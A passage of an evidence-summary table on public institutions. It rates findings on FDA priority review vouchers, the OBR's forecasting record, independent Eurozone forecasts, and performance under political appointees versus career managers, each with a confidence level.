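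| FDA vouchers | Ordinary reviews and reviews with a senior council | Faster for several drugs, but some targets missed | Unknown | Moderate that the programme saved time; low that the council did |
| OBR's record | Treasury forecasts before 2010 and independent ones after | Ten weeks' notice before a budget; no measured comparison | Smaller errors on growth and borrowing | Moderate |
| Frankel and Schreger | Eurozone countries with and without independent forecasts | Not measured | Less false optimism when deficits were over the limit | Moderate |
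| Lewis | Appointees and career managers | Not measured | Lower scores under appointees | Moderate that the gap is real; low on its cause |
| Gallo and Lewis | Campaign or party appointees and other managers | Not measured | Lower scores under campaign or party appointees | Moderate that the gap is real; low to moderate on its cause |
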